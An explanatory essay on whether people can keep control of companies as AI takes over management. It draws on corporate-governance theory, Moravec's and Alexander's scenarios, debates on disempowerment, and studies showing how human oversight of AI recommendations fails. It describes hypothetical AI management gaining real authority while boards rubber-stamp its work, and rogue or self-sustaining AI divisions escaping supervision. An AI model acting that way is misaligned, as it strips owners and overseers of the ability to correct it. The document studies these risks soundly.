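# Whether people will keep control of the companies that build advanced robots and AI

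## Who controls a company and what losing that control would mean

The companies that build advanced robots and artificial intelligence (AI) have the same legal structure as companies that make cars or sell insurance. Shareholders own the company and usually elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and is legally responsible for the company's direction, and the chief executive runs the business through managers and staff. People ultimately hold all of these roles, but that may not last. If AI comes to manage companies better or more cheaply than people do, customers, lenders and investors will reward the companies that let it, and competition will push their rivals to do the same. The question is whether people can keep control of a company under this economic pressure, meaning the push towards whatever earns or grows most. Control here means the practical ability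 to set a company's aims, overrule its decisions and replace whoever runs it.

People who owned a company once usually had to control it too. In the Middle Ages a company generally had no legal existence apart from its owners, so anyone who successfully sued it could go after everything the owners had. According to the lawyer Scherer (2016) in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, people who risked that much wanted a large say in the business, so companies rarely had more than a handful of owners and struggled to raise money. The modern corporation removed this obstacle by being a legal person, which makes contracts and holds property in its own name, and by giving its owners limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. This made it tolerable to own part of a business without watching over it.

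### One decision, from the shareholders to the factory floor

Suppose a robot maker is deciding whether to open a second factory. It is incorporated in Delaware, the US state whose company law governs many of the largest American corporations.

The idea for a new factory will probably start well below the top. A head of manufacturing sees that the existing plant cannot keep up with orders, compares sites and costs, and sends a proposal upwards. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, distinguish between initiating a decision, ratifying it, implementing it, and monitoring how it turned out and giving out rewards. Here the managers initiate and implement the decision, while the board ratifies and monitors it. The chief executive can reject the proposal or take it to the board, and can perhaps approve it alone if it is small enough. The board sets that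 limit, since under Delaware's *General Corporation Law* executives have whatever duties the bylaws and the board's resolutions give them. The board can refuse the factory, send the plan back, cancel it half-built, or dismiss the chief executive who proposed it.

Shareholders may have no say in whether a company builds a factory. According to Open Casebook, a law textbook, the authority to manage a company lies with its board, not its shareholders. Shareholders generally vote on board members, auditors, mergers and new issues of shares. A company can build a factory with profits or a bank loan without any of these votes, but it might need one if it pays with a large issue of new shares.

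A shareholder who thinks the factory is a mistake can sell their shares or sue, but a lawsuit will probably fail. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty and care. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess their decision if most of them had no conflicting interest and they acted in good faith and with due care. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, adds that the rule holds even if the decision later looks unwise. But if most of the directors owned the land under the factory, they would generally have to show that the deal was entirely fair to the company.

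Shareholders' remaining option is to change the board. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove directors with or without a reason. Many companies make this harder by dividing the board into classes with staggered terms. Shareholders can then remove a director early only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. With three classes, one elected each year, replacing a majority takes two annual meetings, and the factory may already be built by then.

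Workers have no place in this legal chain, but strikes give them considerable leverage. In June 2026 workers at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai voted 92% in favour of authorising a strike and demanded a veto over robots in their factories, according to Stan's *Hyundai robot strike* (2026). Pay and the retirement age were also at issue, and were probably the larger part of the dispute. Hyundai lost about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales to 60 hours of strikes, according to the Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The tentative settlement in August brought higher pay, 500 new production jobs over two years and, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026), a promise to "transparently share the progress of new businesses and technologies". 권 and 황's *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직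 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (2026) also describes an agreement to respond jointly as new technology comes in. None of these accounts reports that the workers won the veto they had demanded.

### Owning without controlling

In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the economist Means (1931) split ownership into an interest in a business, meaning the expectation of benefiting from it, and power over it. The two usually went together but need not. A child who inherits a firm has a great deal to gain from it but almost no power over it, because that power belongs to a guardian, who may gain very little. Shareholders in a large company can end up in the child's position. Means therefore attributed control to whoever has the actual power to choose the board or most of it. He allowed for exceptions, such as a bank that dictates policy to a company that owes it a lot of money.

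Managers with hardly any shares could hold that power when no shareholder had enough stock to swing an election alone. At the end of 1929, for example, the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad had 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest together had 2.7%. In practice, an ordinary shareholder could either ignore the vote or sign a proxy, a form that handed the vote to a committee picked by the management. The managers could thus virtually choose their own successors. Means found the nearest parallel in the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next pope.

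Means then sorted the 200 largest American companies outside finance by who controlled them. Management controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's combined wealth. Owners of half or more of the stock controlled only 11%, with 6% of the wealth. In about another fifth, people used a legal device to control the company with a small stake. The Van Sweringen brothers, by stacking one holding company on another, controlled eight railroads with over $2 billion in assets on an investment of less than $20 million. Multi-class shares, which give some holders more votes than others, can also give control to people with a small stake. Means admitted that many of his classifications were "careful guesses", and he lacked reasonably reliable information for more than a third of the firms, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, though the general pattern is harder to dismiss.

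With the lawyer Adolf Berle, Means carried this work into *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the source of most later argument about corporate control. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) shows that Berle and Means worried less that managers would be lazy than that they would enrich themselves, and looked to the law to stop it. Their 1932 book also called attention to corporate power, but Tsuk (2005) observes that corporate lawyers remember it instead for the split between ownership and control. Corporate power is a separate worry, because shareholders might regain every power they have lost over managers and the company could still have too much power over everyone else.

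### What the split costs, and what contains it

In 1776 Adam Smith complained that company directors were "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own". Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, generalised the complaint. Whenever one party engages another to act on its behalf and lets it make some of the decisions, their interests will differ somewhat, and the difference has a cost. The owners spend money on monitoring the manager, and the manager spends money on guarantees of good behaviour. The manager will still do some things the owners would not have chosen, which causes what Jensen and Meckling call the residual loss. The agency cost is the sum of both parties' spending and this loss.

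If a robot maker's chief executive owns 5% of the shares, each dollar the company wastes costs her five cents. She may want a grander factory than the company needs, but if the prestige is worth only three cents to her for each dollar wasted, her modest shareholding is enough to deter her. It won't deter her from taking the dollar for herself, because she then loses five cents and gains a hundred. Ma and Shleifer use this kind of reasoning to explain why Jensen and Meckling, who had perks in mind, relied on incentives and markets, while Berle and Means, who had self-dealing in mind, relied on law. Which remedy makes sense depends on what one expects the manager to do wrong. The same will presumably be true of an AI manager, whose faults may not resemble either of these.

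Jensen and Meckling thought that no arrangement could eliminate agency costs. Some drift between what owners want and what managers do is therefore normal in a large company, and does not by itself mean that the owners have lost control.

Fama and Jensen argue that companies run by managers who own little of them survive because no one both proposes and approves the same decision. A head of manufacturing who wants a new factory, for example, needs the board's approval. The board doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's word, because it can also hear from other senior managers and from people lower down, who learn a good deal about their colleagues by working with them. The threat of a takeover is a further check, since an outsider can buy the shares or win the votes and replace the managers. According to Ma and Shleifer, 143 of the 500 largest American companies lost their independence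 in the 1980s.

This is an argument from survival. The fact that the arrangement is common is stronger evidence that companies can live with it than that boards check their managers well. Fama and Jensen concede that a chief executive sometimes dominates, and they expect companies that don't really separate managing from checking to suffer in competition. They also argue that the form of organisation that survives is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. The same reasoning would count against human ratification if it ever became the expensive part.

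### When delegation becomes loss of control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective power to decide, and presents a mathematical model of how one person can hold the first while another holds the second. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but will sensibly refrain when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. Whoever has the information then has real authority. Executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose, boards may defer to executives, and shareholders have limited control over boards.

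All of this is delegation, not a loss of control. Delegation means letting someone or something else decide while keeping the right to take the decision back, and shareholders have done it for centuries. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what their officers report, although it expects them to read critically. A board that approves the factory based on a paper from the head of manufacturing still controls the company, and it would not lose that control merely because an AI system wrote the paper.

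*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction for humanity as a whole. People who hand over decisions may still have effective decision rights, other options, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The danger begins when these no longer offer a realistic way to take the decisions back. The argument is conceptual and does not estimate how likely this is, but the criterion also applies to a single company. People lose control of a company when the means of revising its aims and replacing its managers no longer work, whatever its charter provides.

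It is not always clear in advance whether a large shareholder can remove a company's management. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had been in substantial control of Standard Oil of Indiana for years, with 14.5% of the voting stock, when he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy machinery, and the whole board sided with Stewart. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers and wrote to the shareholders himself, at considerable expense. Four days before the 1929 election, both camps were reportedly claiming a majority. Rockefeller won with 59% of all the votes and removed Stewart. Gardiner Means thought this case probably marked the boundary between control by a minority shareholder and control by management, because if Stewart had won, one would have to say that management controlled the company.

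Rockefeller needed more than votes to replace Stewart. He had to find out that something was wrong, shareholders had to be able to follow the dispute, and someone else had to be able to do Stewart's job. An AI management might remove any of these conditions without changing shareholders' votes. If a board could replace its AI managers only by bankrupting the company, it would be hard to say whether the board still had control, because it would keep the right to replace them but have lost most of the ability.

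Three outcomes are possible, depending on who could still pass the test. In the first, people in general keep control. AI may do most of the managing, but shareholders, directors, staff and, through the law, the public can still correct it. In the second, only a few people keep control. For example, a founder might direct AI systems that do work that once took thousands of employees, each of whom could have objected or resigned, and nobody else could intervene. In the third, no person has control. Directors still meet and shareholders still vote, but nothing they decide changes what the company does.

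If a founder holds votes that no investor can overturn, the founder may be able to resist pressure to automate the company's management, but nobody else has a way to replace the founder.

### Companies that can staff themselves

Most companies that automate have to buy their machines from somebody else. A company that makes robots or AI can use its product in its own plants and offices, at cost and before any customer has it. Hyundai is an early example. Atlas, the humanoid robot its workers were worried about, is made by Boston Dynamics, which belongs to Hyundai's group. Hyundai plans to start using Atlas at its plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028, first to put parts in sequence, and expects it to assemble components by 2030. 虎嗅网's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026) reports that the Georgia plant opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, or roughly one robot for every two people,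 compared with about one for every seven at a traditional car factory. Atlas has no date yet for the Korean plants. The union there wants an agreement before the robots enter, which is shrewd because a strike reduces a carmaker's output by tens of thousands of vehicles only while the lines need people.

A robot like Atlas could replace workers on the factory floor. Companies that make AI models could also replace their own middle managers, because the models can do office work such as drafting the factory proposal, checking the budget and supervising other AI systems. This would save on salaries, but according to Fama and Jensen, a board learns what its top managers are doing from the people who would be replaced. An AI system might in principle keep a far better record than any middle manager's memory. But the directors would then be judging management by the reports of a system that is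 part of management and that their own company built.

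## The argument that human owners stay in charge of automated companies

If AI takes over a company's factory work and then its management, the shareholders may be the only people left in it. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought people could still keep control of such companies. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected robots to reason as well as people by 2040 and fully automated companies to be operating around the middle of the century. He describes how people would live off these companies and govern them, starting with dividends and ending with the companies' own motives.

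### Owners, voters and built-in law

Moravec expected that as robots take over farming and manufacturing, more people will earn their living by selling services to one another. But service workers today depend on customers who earn their money in those industries. If nobody works there, money accumulates in the robot companies, and in the extreme case warehouses fill with goods that people cannot afford. Moravec answered that people can draw an income from a company without working in it. A more efficient machine can replace a worker, but "in the present legal system, owners remain unless they sell out". Shareholders would go on collecting dividends and spending them on other people's services, much as feudal lords lived off their serfs and gave work to the tradesmen in town.

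He expected the majority to object to this and vote to tax the robot companies and share out the proceeds. He suggested calling the payments a pension, with a retirement age that fell gradually towards birth. He saw no precedent or motive for giving robots the vote, so he thought people would keep this power when they had few others. He also mentioned a proposal from the early 1980s by James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Most people would live off their shares, and anyone who squandered them could work for somebody else.

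The argument starts with owners whom no machine can replace, but it ends up relying on voters, who can take most of what those owners earn. An owner's position is then only as secure as the law that protects it, and the argument depends on whether voters can make companies much cleverer than themselves obey that law.

Moravec thought people could keep control of automated companies, partly because companies are easy to punish. A company has no legal right to life, and the authorities can fine, restrict or dissolve it even if it has nobody to imprison. He also wanted to build the law into the companies, as some present-day proposals for law-abiding AI do. A powerful reasoning system would make a company's plans, while a much simpler set of rules determined which outcomes it aimed for. Those rules could include all of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions. A company built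 like this would not set out to cheat, but it might interpret the law creatively, so people would need to spend some time tuning the rules. If a company still went rogue, "police" clauses would make law-abiding companies stop serving it or use force against it. Antitrust clauses would make overgrown companies split up.

Under the police clauses, other companies can contain one that sabotage or an accident has corrupted. The clauses look weakest when the fault lies in the built-in law, because the other companies probably share it, and this is when people would need the clauses most. Moravec also predicted that companies competing for customers would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". He treated this as a matter of selling things, but companies could also use these models to influence how their customers vote on company taxes.

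Two years later, the novelist Charles Platt raised some of these doubts with Moravec in "Superhumanism," an article for *Wired*. Platt asked whether robot-run companies would look for loopholes and cheat on their taxes. Moravec admitted that a malfunction could produce a rogue corporation and brought up the police and antitrust provisions. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to repair the first, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the corporate laws that controlled them, and he called this the most important thing humanity would ever do.

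He then described how people might lose control. Companies would move research into space, where energy is cheap and there are no regulators. If the parent company went out of business, its research division would carry on without supervision, as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In the 1993 essay he had explained that such a division's built-in laws would rarely apply to the situations it met, and would matter less and less as it redesigned itself. In another extract from the interview, kept in Elon University's database of predictions, he describes machines spreading back towards Earth and adds: "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." This did not trouble him, because he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's successors. Moravec described a long and comfortable retirement for people, but never claimed that they would stay in charge for good.

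Owners can lose a company without selling it. When a company fails, its shareholders usually lose everything and its assets pass to someone else. Moravec's claim about owners is therefore true only of companies that survive.

### A company with nobody left in it

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined removing the owners too. *Ascended Economy?*, published on Slate Star Codex, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the profit serves people's other goals.

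Now an algorithm that designs better batteries replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a business-running AI replaces the chief executive. Each replacement is a good decision for a company maximising its shareholders' returns. Next, a venture capital fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. The customers change too, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. No single step looks like a loss of control, but by the end no part of the company has a goal other than growth.

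An economy like this could in principle run without human customers. Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts either money or the other's product as payment. The two could trade and expand indefinitely, even if no one else wanted their products.

Alexander then argues against himself. People set up the first companies, so those had to sell to people, and later ones had to sell to people or to companies that did. Nobody wants a closed loop of steel and robots, so nobody would pay for one, and it could only arise by accident. He applies the same reasoning to ownership. Companies may own companies that own other companies, but people put up the original money, which makes them the "stockholders of last resort". He is unsure of this and adds "is this right?" in brackets.

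The argument is right about where the money came from, but a chain of ownership doesn't have to end in a person. Alexander himself considers a philanthropist who endows an automated charity to support mathematical research for ever. He thinks such entities would matter only in proportion to their wealth, perhaps 0.1% of the economy. But that share could grow. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets a year, and if an automated economy returned far more than 5%, a foundation could meet this requirement and still grow richer every year.

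Alexander also worries about the layers of ownership in between. If each layer's goals differ slightly from those of the layer before it, the hundredth layer's goals could be far from anything a person would choose. He didn't expect such an economy, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory first, but the problem of layers doesn't depend on superintelligence.

### A hundred layers

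Suppose that 100 layers separate people from a company and that each is 99% faithful to the one above it. If the losses compound, about 37% of the original aim survives (0.99^100). At 99.9% per layer, about 90% survives, and at 95%, less than 1% does. The number of layers matters just as much as the faithfulness of each one. Suppose a saver's pension fund hires an asset manager, which holds shares in a parent company, which owns a subsidiary. The subsidiary is four layers away from the saver, and at 99% per layer, 96% of the saver's aim survives.

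This calculation treats each layer's errors as independent of the others', which leaves out most of what would matter in practice. If an aim is represented as a direction, and agreement between two aims as the cosine of the angle between them, 99% agreement is a turn of about eight degrees. If every layer turns in a random direction, many of the turns partly cancel, and average agreement at the hundredth layer is the 37% above. If every layer turns the same way, the eleventh layer's aim is roughly at right angles to what the people at the top wanted, and the next few layers work against them. Economic pressure could plausibly turn every layer the same way, since it rewards them all for favouring whatever earns most.

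Assuming that layers fail independently can also make control look weaker than it is. Suppose instead that each layer has a 99% chance of passing on its instructions intact, and that all 100 layers run on copies of the same AI model. The copies might then succeed or fail together, in which case instructions would get through the whole chain intact 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, every layer would have the same fault, so none is likely to detect it.

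The calculation also leaves out correction. If the people at the top can inspect the hundredth company themselves, or take it to court, they can undo the drift no matter how many layers it came through.

### Whether owners would keep their income

"Owners remain" could mean that owners keep their income from the company or that they keep control of it. In Gardiner Means's example, a child who inherits a firm run by a guardian has the income but not the control. Both claims are disputed, for different reasons.

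In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) argues that human owners would lose power even if everyone remained peaceful. Millidge compares them to the landed aristocracy just before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when factories and railways needed enormous investment, yet within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role. Most of the growth came from new firms in new industries, which landowners could not easily identify or buy into. Many industrialists started with a small loan and expanded by reinvesting their profits. Investors today also cannot buy a share of every startup, and Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own capital from gains that human owners fail to capture.

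Even small losses compound. If newcomers take 1% of the original owners' share in each round of growth, the owners lose half of it after 69 rounds. But they can still get richer if the economy grows fast enough. If it doubles in each round, their wealth grows by a factor of 1.98 while their share falls by 1%. Millidge accepts this, and thinks people might live far better than they do now even as their relative power dwindles. His arithmetic also assumes that none of the newcomers' share returns to people.

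In a discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader questioned the history, pointing out that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only today's titled families, while 18th-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles. Settling the question would require data on what became of the other noble families. A bigger problem with the analogy is that the aristocrats lost out to other people, who could own factories, whereas an AI system currently cannot own anything, so whatever it earns belongs to someone else.

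*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, builds on this and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It starts from the fact that capital has always needed labour. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. Robots that can use the extra hammers would end this effect. The share of income that goes to owners, historically between 20% and 40% in developed countries, would then rise towards 100%. New fortunes would also stop reducing the share of wealth held by old ones. Today the founders of a successful company keep much of the gain from its early growth, but an AI founder is itself capital, so its gains would go to its owner.

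On this view, unless governments tax capital heavily, nearly everything ends up with the people who were richest at the transition, or with those among them and their heirs who save the most and invest for the long run. Few people would be in that group. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of the public stock that households owned, and the poorer half held 1%. Human owners could therefore stay in charge while most people owned next to nothing.

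Trammell and Patel disagree with Millidge mainly about whether the AI systems that start and run businesses will remain somebody's property. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel simply assume that these systems will. In *Dos Capital*, he argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it because they will be the best investors, and if they aren't allowed to, they will find it very hard to do business. Companies offer a way around both problems, since an AI system can run a company that owns property while people own the shares. But this only helps if the shareholders can control the company.

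One reader, replying to Millidge, supposes that people can build AI that reliably does what its owners want, which researchers call solving alignment, and that this AI performs as well as any rival's. Human owners would then be like aristocrats who entered the Industrial Revolution with X% of the capital and also had X% of the industrialists and X% of the workers devoted to making them richer. The reader concludes that these owners would probably keep most of the capital, provided there was no violence.

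### What property depends on

The argument depends heavily on this proviso. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that property rights are entries in government databases that last only while someone has the power to enforce them. The Aztecs' gold did not protect them from the Spanish. The essay also asks whether a chief executive whose AI obeyed only him would step down because the board pointed out its legal right to remove him. Rockefeller's votes were enough to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana presumably because both sides expected the courts to enforce the result.

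Scott Alexander, replying in the comments, agrees that nobody keeps anything if AI doesn't do what people want. But AI companies already train their models to follow a written specification, and he expects future specifications to continue to require models to serve their users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. An economy with recognisable money and property could then grow out of the present one. A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey him alone would have to get the change past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government. Another reader asked whether it would be as hard for the company as a whole to use its AI to benefit itself at everyone else's expense. Alexander's safeguards look weaker in that case, because the staff and shareholders would stand to gain.

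Owners could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. In the LessWrong discussion *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a contributor imagines some nobles making the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that the others lose out "by due process rather than violence". Shareholders might lose a company in a similar way, by approving a series of lawful share issues, loans and mergers that they don't understand.

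A state might not go on protecting people who contributed nothing to it. The blogger L Rudolf L argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that modern states have looked after their people partly out of self-interest. States needed skilled workers and prosperous customers, and they had to take notice when an important industry went on strike. This reason disappears once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any work a person can, does the work and the fighting. People then have to rely on the state's benevolence.

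Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that the means of destruction may remain widely spread. According to a critical reply, however, if ordinary people could threaten the state with engineered viruses, the state would have a motive to keep fewer of them around. Mowshowitz credits the reply's main points to Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Existing welfare states offer more reassuring evidence. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not value highly, above all the elderly. This is only modestly reassuring, since pensioners live among voters who expect to grow old themselves and whose work still pays for the pensions.

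Even a willing state might struggle to collect the money. Moravec had warned that communities which taxed robot companies too heavily would drive them away, and Trammell and Patel show how fast this could happen. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so that all new investment goes to the other. With a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital after around a decade. With a return of 100%, this takes no more than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think that only a tax coordinated across countries would work. Alexander is more optimistic. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his Astral Codex Ten reply to L Rudolf L, he calls it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene, because voters who tolerate great wealth today may feel differently about immortal plutocrats who do no work.

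A state strong enough to defend the shareholders of automated companies can also take whatever share of the companies' profits it likes. If the state is too weak to tax these companies, it is probably also too weak to defend their shareholders.

### Whether owners would keep their say

Millidge's last argument is that shareholders might have no control over a company even while it keeps paying them dividends. Investors with money in many companies have little reason to study any one of them, while its managers know it from the inside. Owners' control is already mostly limited to stopping the worst abuses. AI managers would also be faster than their owners, probably cleverer, better at coordinating with one another, and working in industries that few people understood. Millidge thinks the point of no return could come long before people lost their share of the capital. The AI would then hold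 the real authority, while shareholders' authority would be only formal. People might not notice for years, since owners who receive good dividends have no reason to test whether they can replace the management.

L Rudolf L expects the opposite, at least for people who already have capital. Turning money into results is surprisingly hard at present because the most talented people are rare, difficult to recognise and often committed to their own goals. His example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and fell far behind it despite what he describes as much better funding, though a reader disputes the claim about funding. He argues that AI removes this obstacle because anyone with enough computing power can copy the best AI engineer, and the copies will work on whatever they are told to. An owner would no longer need to persuade talented employees,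 who can argue or leave.

The argument assumes that owners can tell whether the AI is doing what they want. A reader of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* suspected that people who rely on vastly superintelligent advisers to carry out their wishes have already handed control to the advisers. Reliable alignment would answer this objection for a founder who owns most of a company and gives the AI its orders. It would do less for a million small shareholders, who don't give orders, because even a perfectly obedient AI would probably take its instructions from the board or the chief executive.

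Trammell and Ho rank the schemes for sharing the wealth of automated companies by how much control they give people over the companies. A basic income paid in government cash gives the least, because people can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund, which holds shares for the whole country, lets the state act as a shareholder too, even if the company moves abroad. Citizens who own shares themselves can collect dividends directly and, unless the shares are non-voting, vote without going through the state. But the ranking isn't strict, because one large fund that uses its votes aggressively may influence a company more than millions of people with a few shares each.

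Moravec's lifelong pension belongs at the bottom of this scale. The place of Albus's proposal depends on who would vote the trusts' stock, which Moravec's summary leaves out. If the trustees voted it, citizens would be in the same position as Means's child, with the trustees acting as their guardians in every company they owned.

Trammell and Ho also describe a more drastic arrangement, mostly to show how far the principle could go. Each citizen would own a valuable piece of equipment with a switch to shut it down. People could then stop production as strikers do, even if no one worked in the factory. They admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that building such switches into critical infrastructure would be very risky. But owners could use the switches even if management refused to count their votes.

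The written specifications that AI companies give their models may do more than share ownership to determine who controls automated companies. Alexander suggests that the US government should check whether these documents require a model to obey its parent company or the government when the two conflict. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could get a company to change the specification to favor the government. Neither version would require the model to listen to shareholders, so their influence would depend on whether the company or the government still listened to them.

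## How decisions pass to AI while people keep the formal power

An AI system does not need legal power to run a company. A board can keep approving every budget while an AI works out what the budgets should be, without any change to the bylaws. How much the board still decides depends on how often its members know enough to disagree with the AI.

### How an adviser comes to decide

Aghion and Tirole modelled a boss and a subordinate, but their model also fits a company director with an AI adviser. The director has the formal power to choose any option. If she works out which option is best, she picks it, whatever the AI recommends. If she doesn't, she approves the AI's recommendation, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. If neither has an answer, nothing happens. The AI has real authority whenever she approves its recommendation without working out the answer herself.

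Let E be the chance that the director works out the best option and e the chance that the AI does. The AI may be judging by different aims, so let a be the chance that its choice also suits her. A good decision is worth B to her. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of her effort general, but kE²/2 is a convenient choice, since it makes each extra bit of certainty dearer than the last. She can then expect

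EB + (1 − E)eaB − kE²/2.

The first term is her gain from decisions she has worked out, the second is her gain from approving the AI's choices, and the third is her loss from the effort. Raising E increases her gain at the rate B(1 − ae) and her loss at the rate kE, so she chooses the level where the two rates are equal, E = B(1 − ae)/k. The AI effectively makes a share (1 − E)e of all decisions.

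With B and k both set to 1, the results are as follows.

| AI finds an answer (e) | It suits the director (a) | Director works it out (E) | Decisions the AI settles | Director's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.145 | 81% | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.715 | 27% | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.30, but she believes 0.90 | 0.145 | 81% | 0.38 |

Between the first row and the second, the AI's share of the decisions rises from a fifth to four fifths, though the formal rights stay the same. The director checks less because the AI has become a better adviser, and she is better off for it. In the third row the AI is just as capable, but its preferred choice often differs from hers, so she does most of the work herself and its share falls to 27%. Greater capability therefore shifts authority to the AI only if the director also thinks its preferences match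 hers.

But she can act only on how well aligned the AI appears to be. In the last row, she trusts an AI that suits her 30% of the time as though it suited her 90% of the time. About 57% of all decisions go in a direction she would not have chosen, and she does worse than the 0.50 she would get with no adviser. The opposite mistake hurts her just as much. If she wrongly distrusted the AI in the second row, she would waste effort and end up with 0.70 instead of 0.87, though she would still make most decisions herself.

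An overworked director can lose real authority even to an AI she distrusts. If she has to divide her attention among ten such decisions, her chance of working out any one of them falls to a tenth of what it was, and the AI in the third row settles 88% of them. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss is more likely to approve a proposal unexamined when the product it concerns will soon be obsolete. They also remark that directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report usually have to rubber-stamp it.

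The model treats each decision separately, so it leaves out any effect of today's approval on what the director will be able to understand next year. It also assumes that an option the AI prefers never does her serious harm. If one bad approval could bankrupt the company, she would check more, or refuse whatever she couldn't follow. Finally, the model takes the list of options as given. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI, points out that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers approve the result. The model counts a director who carefully picks the best of three factory sites as having decided for herself, although the AI may have discarded thirty others.

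Directors have one advantage when they supervise an AI instead of a person. An AI presumably won't make less effort after being overruled, so directors can check its work as closely as they like. In Aghion and Tirole's original model, a subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him stops looking for good projects, which gives the boss a reason to overrule him less. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a well-run company keeps its bosses slightly overloaded, to leave subordinates some initiative.

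### Whether people catch the mistakes

According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Otherwise, approval risks becoming a formality. A board formally has all of these powers, and experiments give some idea of whether people in that position use them.

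Green (2021) reviewed about 40 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people could not provide the oversight required. The policies also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its human oversight works, and get approval through a democratic public review. Most companies that promise to keep a "human in the loop" would probably struggle to show that their oversight works.

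Newer studies mostly support Green's doubts. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles across three experiments. Some people could consult a chatbot that had been secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a 20-cent bonus combined with instant feedback on their answers raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Directors can have more than 20 cents at stake, but they rarely get instant feedback, since it may take years to learn that building a factory was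 a mistake.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI recommendations affect hiring, which is part of management. In the study, 528 people chose applicants to interview for 16 occupations, from sales engineer to housekeeper. In each exercise they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured neither group, people chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The study matched the applicants' qualifications, so nobody had to accept a worse candidate to follow the AI. This makes the deference easier to excuse, but the result also shows how an AI could set a company's hiring policy without anyone having chosen one.

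In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the tests fail, and sometimes had a fault that the tests didn't reveal. People readily spotted the faults that made the tests fail but often missed the others, while feeling highly confident. They had checked the code, but with generic checks that could not have exposed the fault. In earlier interviews for the same study, one user described how this habit forms, saying "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The model predicts roughly this, since a good record raises the apparent a and lowers E.

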